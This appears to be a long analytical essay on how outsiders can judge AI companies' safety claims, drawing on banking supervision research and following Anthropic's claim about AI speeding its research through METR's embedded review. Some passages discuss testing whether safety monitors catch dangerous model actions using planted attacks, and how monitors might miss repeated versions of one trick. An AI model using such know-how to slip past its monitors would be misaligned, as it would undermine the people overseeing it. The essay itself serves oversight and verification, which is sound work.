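Over the whole period, the banks' risk models look almost perfect. But at the end of 2006, just before they failed in the financial crisis, they would have looked far too cautious. An AI company's clean record with its current models could be equally misleading if its next model is much more capable or gets much wider access to the company's systems.

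Outsiders can still use the traffic-light test on parts of a company's safety argument. Suppose Anthropic claimed that its monitors miss no more than 1% of dangerous actions by its models. A reviewer could plant 250 realistic examples and count the misses. Four or fewer misses would earn a green rating, which monitors that really missed 5% would almost never get. The examples would have to differ from one another, because the monitors might catch or miss all 250 versions of the same trick. The test would provide a measurement instead of an opinion, but only for tricks the reviewer had thought of.

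### What happens when a bank's estimate sets its costs

From 2007, the Basel II rules let large German banks use their own models to decide how much capital they needed for their loans. Each bank estimated the chance that a borrower would default within a year, and a higher estimate meant the bank had to hold more capital. Supervisors had to approve every model before a bank could use it for this purpose.

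Approval came one group of loans at a time, which made a comparison possible. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) looked at firms that had borrowed from two banks, where one bank's estimate already determined its capital and the other's didn't yet. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default in the coming year. The estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower.

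Innocent error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Banks charged similar or higher interest rates on the supposedly safer loans, so their loan officers seem to have known the risk. Banks that were shorter of capital also underestimated the risk by more. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

When an old loan moved to the new system, its estimate didn't change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have simply lowered their existing estimates. The models did worst on loans that banks made after the reform. An examiner looking for altered figures might have found none, and supervisors had already approved the models. Behn and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible, but think banks most likely used their freedom in building the models to reduce the capital they needed.

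A company's estimate of how dangerous its AI is can also determine its costs. The German study suggests looking for an equivalent of the interest rate, meaning a decision that would lose the company money if it underestimated the danger. An outsider could ask whether the company lets the model work unsupervised on systems the business depends on, or what its insurer charges. If a company's risk report calls a model low-risk but the company keeps the model away from its own payroll system, that is some evidence against the report. The company might just be worried about ordinary mistakes, so it should get a chance to explain.

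Trading desks show a similar pattern. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceedances in the next quarter, which more than doubled the usual number. Bad luck in the markets can't easily explain this, since the comparison accounts for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. A weak bank has more to gain from reporting a low risk figure today, even if it may be penalized later.

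The traffic-light boundary also seems to have affected how banks behaved. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceedances in the following quarter as banks just inside the green zone. Begley and colleagues reason that a bank in the green zone has a lot to lose from one more exceedance, while a bank in yellow has already incurred much of the penalty. The yellow-zone banks may instead have had worse models, though it would be odd for model quality to drop so sharply at that exact point. Exceedances were so rare outside 2007–2009 that this comparison probably depends heavily on the crisis years.

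Outsiders should therefore be most careful with an AI company's estimate when it is just below a threshold, or when the company badly needs a release. Company finances are easier to follow than model evaluations, so a journalist with no technical training can check whether a reassuring report came out just before a fundraising round.

### One bank, two sets of examiners

Supervisors' judgement varies too. Since the 1990s, many state-chartered US banks have alternated between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so federal examiners don't come only when a bank is in trouble. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare how the two groups rated the same banks under the same rules.

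Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who more often raised them again. The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, which leaves examiners the most discretion, and it grew when the local economy was weak. State examiners' leniency probably did harm, rather than just correcting for federal examiners who were too harsh. Banks on which the two groups disagreed most were more likely to fail later, and states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures.

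Agarwal and colleagues trace the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, and partly to a lack of money and skilled staff. They found no support for the popular theory that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* notes that the sample covered banks with assets below $10 billion. The finding may therefore not hold for Wall Street banks, or for AI, where evaluators and companies hire from the same small group of people.

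Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The banking evidence supports the second proposal more strongly, because it suggests that an agency's priorities and budget can lead to leniency even when its staff aren't seeking jobs in the industry.

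Alternating reviewers could also help outsiders directly. When only METR reviews a claim, outsiders can't tell how much the verdict depends on METR. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other possible evaluators in October, including Hugging Face. If two organisations took turns answering the same question about Anthropic's models, a consistent difference between them would show how much the answer depends on the reviewer. This won't work if each reviewer covers a separate subject. A predictable schedule also has a drawback, since Agarwal and colleagues found signs that banks made their books look better as a federal examination approached.

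### When supervision lapses

Banks tend to take more risks when supervision weakens. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied a lapse in supervision caused by an office move. In 1983 the regional office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff didn't go with it, and examinations fell sharply. The institutions grew faster and took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. An oil bust also hit the region in the mid-1980s, so it is less certain that the lapse caused the failures than that it caused the earlier risk-taking.

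Shareholders can lose from weak supervision too. In *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, Bisetti (2019) found that an unexpected cut in the Fed's remote supervision of small banks reduced their market value relative to book value by 7%. The banks spent more on monitoring themselves, and managers took more of the gains. If AI works the same way, investors in a frontier company should want a competent outsider to monitor it from inside, even if they care only about money.

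Both studies suggest that supervision does some good, but on-site examiners may still fail to challenge a bank. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its own supervision. His 2009 report, which drew on interviews with staff, described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks, hesitated to contradict their superiors, and worked towards a consensus that tended to weaken criticism. Hindsight may have affected the interviews, but those interviewed were mostly describing their own workplace, and the report criticised the organisation that had commissioned it.

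Economists call it capture when supervisors come to see matters as the firm does. A common protection is to rotate examiners to another bank after a few years. Some knowledge is lost with each move, because the newcomer has to learn how the bank works, and agencies apply rotation unevenly. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office complained in June that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation still had no rotation requirement for the case managers on its supervisory teams.

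### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew about $42 billion in one day. The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Seven weeks after the failure, the Fed published a review of its own supervision. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review.

Examiners had found many problems at the bank before it failed. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had rated it satisfactory overall until the summer of 2022, although it had roughly tripled in size in two years. They downgraded its management that summer and were still preparing an enforcement action when the bank collapsed.

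In 2022 the bank's internal model also showed that higher interest rates would hurt the bank by more than its own limits allowed. Managers responded by changing an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which lowered the measured risk without changing the real risk.

Barr blamed the slow response partly on looser rules for banks of that size and a Fed policy shift that made supervisors gather more evidence before acting. Critics thought this excused the supervisors too easily, since they already had the legal power to intervene. Both explanations could be true. Because the bank had grown so quickly, it also would not have entered the Fed's stress tests until 2024.

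The most troubling part for an outsider is that all 31 findings were secret. A depositor who knew only that examiners supervised the bank would have been wrong to feel reassured. Secrecy has a purpose for banks because publishing a bad rating could start the run that supervisors want to prevent. AI companies have no depositors who could start a run, so the argument for keeping reviewers' criticisms secret is weaker. METR could publish a dated list of its recommendations to each company, marking those still open and removing sensitive details. Readers would learn more from a long list of old, open recommendations than from another statement that the risk is low.

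US bank supervision has since become more restrained. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank and escalate their criticism.

### Testing Amodei's comparison

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company and verify its safety commitments, including any promise to slow down. He wrote that this arrangement had a precedent in banking, which "sometimes involves regulatory 'supervisors' embedded along with employees". Gyges attacked the passage for overstating METR's power.

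| | Resident examiner at a large US bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Works inside the company | Yes | Yes |
| Sees internal records and questions staff | By law | By agreement |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The government | Anthropic |
| Can the company end the access? | No | Yes |
| Powers | Supervisors can restrict, fine or close the bank | Can investigate and publish |
| Findings | Mostly secret | Public, with redactions |
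| Rotation | At some agencies | None announced |

Amodei's comparison fits the first two rows. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks the other rows matter more. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, cites Hill's view that bank supervisors' power makes them fundamentally different from AI evaluators. Supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or force out its managers. Hill says that if an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the evaluators look much like an internal compliance department, which the company could set up on its own.

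METR's lack of a right to stay may be more serious than its lack of power to punish. Bank examiners keep their access even when they annoy the bank, and obstructing a bank examination is a crime in the US. The examiners in Beim's report had that protection and deferred to banks anyway. METR has more reason to be careful, because it needs Anthropic to keep letting it in.

METR is also too small to rotate people easily. Replacing its six-person team at Anthropic every couple of years would require a large share of its experienced staff. METR could instead have someone who has never worked inside Anthropic review each report before publication. That person would be less likely to share the team's loyalties, but also less likely to spot a factual mistake.

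Amodei's side has a reasonable case. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had every power Hill lists and did not use them in time, so legal authority does not guarantee timely action. METR can also tell the public what it found, which bank examiners generally can't. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto but can force a company to make an informed decision before release. If the evaluator has kept a record, a company that knows about a danger and releases the model anyway will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

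Amodei also hasn't presented embedded evaluators as a complete system of regulation. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that in August he endorsed a central AI regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that polices US stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a government agency supervises it. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. If a law eventually gives evaluators a right of entry, they will have learned what to ask for from a few years of voluntary access. Without such a law, Anthropic will have benefited from the comparison with bank supervisors without accepting anything like their authority.

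Stronger supervision could also favour the companies asking for it. Hill points out that continuous supervision is expensive and that large firms can absorb the cost more easily. Under the German reform, only the largest banks could afford to build the models, and they expanded their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed on the old system. An AI law could limit this problem by applying only to companies that spend above a high threshold and charging them in proportion to their size.

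Embedded evaluators may struggle even with the job Amodei gave them, because a promise to slow down is hard to verify. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent rate of improvement was about twice its earlier rate, but thought 1.3 or 3 times was also plausible. If Anthropic promised to slow down by a third, from 2 times the earlier rate to about 1.3 times, METR might not be able to tell whether it had. Embedded evaluators would find it easier to verify a promise about something they can count, such as the computing power used to train the next model.

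The automatic penalty may be the part of bank supervision most worth copying. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had to decide when the evidence was strong enough to act, and they kept gathering more. Under the Basel rules, a bank with ten exceedances faces higher capital requirements without anyone having to argue for them. Fixed thresholds give companies a reason to adjust their numbers, as the banks near the yellow zone probably did, so someone outside the company has to do the counting. Anthropic could try this without waiting for a law by agreeing to suspend a model's access to sensitive internal systems if the company's monitors miss ten of 250 attacks planted by METR. The suspension would last until METR had repeated the test. METR could not enforce the agreement, but it could publish how many attacks the monitors missed.

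## One claim judged from start to finish

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had just begun eleven weeks of work inside the company on the same question, and it published two documents about it on 5 November. This makes the claim a good test of how much an outsider could reasonably have believed at each stage.

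### Faster than what?

"A factor of 2" could refer to at least three quantities:

- personal productivity: how much more each researcher gets done
- AI's contribution: how much faster the company's research moves than it would without AI
- the pace of improvement: how much faster the models are getting better than they used to, for any reason

How much faster researchers write code can differ greatly from how much faster models improve. A researcher who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish, and models may improve faster because the company hired more people.

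Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the claim as being about AI's contribution. Anthropic's policy also sets an early warning threshold for automated research, which a LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". That wording sounds more like a measure of the pace of improvement than of AI's contribution. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI's contribution was below 2 and still have crossed its own threshold.

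The claim also has two parts that need separate verdicts. The first is that AI was speeding up research by a large amount on 15 July, and the second is that this amount was less than 2.

### What the public evidence showed in August

Most of the public evidence was about code. Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. The Risk Report, as quoted by Benzinga, credited Claude with a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems.

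In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded from the code figures that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagreed. To illustrate the reasoning, suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every extra piece of code needs a matching amount of other work, such as planning experiments. Even if writing code took no time, researchers could only double the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. They actually merged 8 times as much, so the other work can't limit them that strictly.

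This works only if the extra code is as useful as the old code. If Claude writes long-winded code, or engineers now merge scripts they would once have skipped, researchers could produce 8 times as many lines with a much smaller gain. Kwa stated this assumption, but no outsider could check it.

Anthropic had also published a staff survey in which the estimated productivity gain from its Mythos model was about 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt doubted the figure and asked what question staff had answered and how long they had spent answering it. He also wanted Anthropic to give its best estimate of a precisely defined speed-up, even if it had to redact the reasons. The public Risk Report didn't contain that estimate, which would have been the most useful number in August.

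Outsiders had little to go on for the pace of improvement. A commentary published the day after the Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" with less conviction than before, because models were scoring near the top of its best tests. The public also learned only that week, from coverage such as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), that the company had a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anyone who had plotted Anthropic's progress from its launches was missing the latest point. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who also writes as thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,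 in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Revenue looked more dramatic but was harder to interpret. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10-fold a year throughout, and OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's growth had sped up.

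In mid-August, an outsider could be fairly confident that AI was helping Anthropic's researchers, but had almost no way to tell a factor of 1.2 from one of 1.9. The second half of the claim depended mostly on Anthropic's word. The banking evidence is a reason for caution, because banks' risk figures were least reliable when the banks were close to a threshold.

### The estimate in the private version

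Anthropic showed METR a private version of the Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used other figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

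The public statement was an honest summary of Anthropic's best guess, which was that the factor was probably below 2. But it left readers worse informed than they needed to be. A reader who knew only that the factor was between 1 and 2 might have guessed 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic considered 2 or more plausible. It is hard to see how publishing "just below 2" would have helped a competitor.

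In its review of this part of the Risk Report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold to be crossed before the danger is high. METR also returned to a criticism it had made in May (METR 2026), that Anthropic's previous report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic was at least responding to that criticism.

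### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR based the longer assessment on interviews and Anthropic's records. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more than it expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic for their benchmark scores.

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For models Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most staff got access. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, which amounts to almost two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

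The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, below the interval.

The figure also depends on what METR assumed about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. If many tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in ability lets a model pass many of them at once, and its score overstates its progress. Different assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

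The lower figure of 1.4 is the better guide if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, but not if other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. An outsider can't tell from the published evidence which of METR's two explanations is right, and whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could depend on the answer.

METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks was that the pace had doubled, though it considered 1.3 or 3 times plausible too. It didn't base this estimate on the index alone, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that by October AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

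Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### From the pace of improvement to AI's contribution

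METR's "twice as fast" describes the pace of improvement, while Anthropic's August claim was about AI's contribution. A rough calculation connects them. If the pace is P times the old one, the acceleration is P − 1. If AI accounts for 80% of that, the pace without AI would have been 1 + 0.2 × (P − 1), so

AI's contribution = P / [1 + 0.2 × (P − 1)]

| Pace of improvement | Where the figure comes from | AI's contribution |
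|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | METR's plausible low figure | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | All developers' models included | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | Anthropic's index | 1.6 |
| 2 | METR's overall judgement | 1.7 |
| 3 | METR's plausible high figure | 2.1 |

On METR's central figures, Anthropic's claim could therefore still have been true in October, three months after the date it described. AI's contribution would reach 2 only if the pace rose to about 2.7 times the old one. The calculation probably underestimates AI's contribution somewhat, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. It also treats METR's guess of 80% as a measurement.

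The same table helps in judging earlier forecasts. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's forecast was well below METR's central figure if it referred to the pace of improvement, but about right if it referred to AI's contribution and the 1.4 figure turns out to be the best one. Either way, one low forecast is weak evidence about Greenblatt's other predictions. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance, and that scepticism may yet prove right.

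Anthropic's publications had come closer. About six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a speed-up of at least 1.5, and one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer internal models. Before November, careful readers of system cards could therefore have come close to METR's benchmark result, but they couldn't have known how much the internal models would raise it or how METR interpreted the evidence that benchmarks don't capture.

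### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment because the evidence might help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said the missing details also had commercial value.

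Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy than most companies do. If AI is speeding up AI research, a description of how Anthropic does it could be dangerous in a competitor's hands. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The index rose about 1.9 times as fast | METR's method and its alternative results | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models |
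| The overall pace about doubled | The index result | Much of the other evidence, which Anthropic redacted |
| Training compute doesn't explain it | METR's statement that it is confident | Anthropic's internal compute data |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Some remarks from staff | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh other causes |
| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

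The bottom row matters most to anyone worried about the future, and readers can check it least. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Publishing everything wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, though. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

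### Objections to METR's reading

Some critics think METR's figure may be too high, or may mean less than it seems. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the central finding but points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Faster progress on those tasks may not carry over to deciding which question to ask, which is also part of research. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make almost any later pace look fast. Including the newest internal models makes a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but a year is still a short period from which to infer a new trend.

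Mowshowitz objects from the other direction, arguing that the result should have surprised nobody because the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra as concluding from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wasn't describing its official finding. That conclusion goes further than the review, which called a crossing in July plausible. But Cotra was judging the situation in November, and a company could easily go from just under 2 to just over 2 in four months.

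### Combining the sources

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether AI's contribution at Anthropic was at least 1.5 by October, and starts with even odds. Bayes' rule says to multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence:

final odds = starting odds × ratio for the company's statement × ratio for the review

Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster. It probably would have said this if the contribution was at least 1.5, but it might well have said it anyway, since it was preparing to sell shares and the claim would appeal to investors. I therefore give the statement a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If METR had reached its conclusion independently, its review might deserve a ratio of 4. The odds would then be 1 × 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

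If METR had only read Anthropic's report and found it persuasive, the ratio for the review might fall to 1.5. The odds would then be 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. These ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often Anthropic or METR makes such statements when they are false. Readers can substitute their own.

METR falls between these cases. It took no payment, chose its own methods and interviewed about fifteen staff. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic invited METR in and supplied the data. If Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models were wrong, METR's main measurement would be wrong too. A ratio of 2.5 would give odds of 3.75 to 1, or a probability of 79%.

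Further coverage of METR's figure adds almost no evidence. An outsider who read the figure in Bot Mutiny, then in Lorica's newsletter and then in Chan and Huamani's story for the Associated Press would have seen one piece of evidence three times. Even Cotra's endorsement should get a ratio close to 1, because Cotra had read the same report and works for the organisation that wrote it.

The result for the threshold is different. An outsider who again starts with even odds that Anthropic had not crossed it by 15 July could give the company's "not yet" a ratio of 1.5. METR's finding that a crossing was plausible is evidence against that claim, so its ratio must be below 1. If it is two thirds, the two ratios cancel out and the odds are even again. METR's review removed most of the reason to be confident that Anthropic was right, though it didn't show that Anthropic was wrong.

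### A verdict for a regulator

A regulator can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, and doesn't need to be sure before acting. If a false alarm would cost F and a missed crossing would cost M, it makes sense to act whenever the probability of a crossing is above F / (F + M). If a miss would be four times as costly as a false alarm, the regulator should act at anything above 20%. The verdict might read:

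*We are about 80% confident that AI is substantially speeding up Anthropic's research. We put the chance that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by July at about 50%, and higher by October. We will treat the threshold as crossed. This view depends heavily on METR's judgement and on data that Anthropic supplied. We would reverse it if the withheld evidence showed that the old pace had been understated, or if a second reviewer with full access put the current pace below 1.5.*

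The regulator should require a higher probability before taking a more burdensome action. A 50% chance is ample reason to demand an updated estimate every month and send in a second reviewer, but a weaker reason to stop a company's research.

The regulator would also want to see what Anthropic removed. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees because he wants Congress to see the full report and whatever else the company knows. A request without legal force may not be enough. When Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic about its security incidents, the office had to write again with a list of questions the company hadn't fully answered.

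The main argument against a subpoena is that a leak from Congress could help other developers speed up, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Congress could reduce that risk by having a few members and technical staff read the material in a closed session. They should ask first for the analysis of bottlenecks, the scores behind the index, and every estimate of the speed-up that Anthropic has made since July. The estimates would be particularly useful because they would show whether the speed-up had gone from "just below 2" to "above 2" while the published answer was still "not yet".

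### A verdict for an academic

An academic has no decision to make by Friday and should claim only what the published evidence supports:

*Anthropic's capability index has probably risen faster since October 2025 than before (about 85% confidence). The size of the increase is poorly determined, with reasonable analyses giving anything from 1.1 to 2.9. AI is a plausible main cause, but the published evidence can't establish its share. The result depends on Anthropic's scores for models that nobody outside has tested.*

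Outsiders can check this against later models. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old pace for the 18 months from October 2025 to April 2027, they will end up about 18 months ahead of the old trend. At 1.4 times the old pace, they will be about seven months ahead. Once Anthropic releases models from that period, academics can score them without its help, and the difference between these outcomes should be visible. The check could still fail if benchmarks run out of hard questions, and Kinniment and colleagues have already found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

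Finding out how much of the change is due to AI would be harder. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which Anthropic randomly withheld its strongest model from some research projects and compared the results. A competitive company would probably refuse to do this for long, but even a few weeks would provide better evidence than the Slack polls.

### A verdict for a journalist

Most readers will remember one sentence, so a journalist has to decide which qualification is too important to cut. Chan and Huamani's story opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It mentioned only later that the estimate applied to well-specified tasks. "AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research" would be a worse mistake, because METR thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration but not all of it. A fair version might be:

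*Anthropic is probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as it used to on tasks with clear goals, according to METR, an outside group that spent eleven weeks studying the company's data. METR thinks AI itself is the main reason, but says the true figure could be much lower or higher. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.*

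A journalist could be about 90% confident in that paragraph, because it mostly reports what METR found and who withheld what. They should be much less confident that the pace has doubled. The story would need rewriting if METR corrected its analysis, if another evaluator with similar access disagreed, or if Anthropic released the evidence.

The journalist can also ask Anthropic why the public report said "not yet by a factor of 2" when the private one gave an estimate just below 2, and what the estimate is now. Anthropic can answer both questions without revealing any research secrets.
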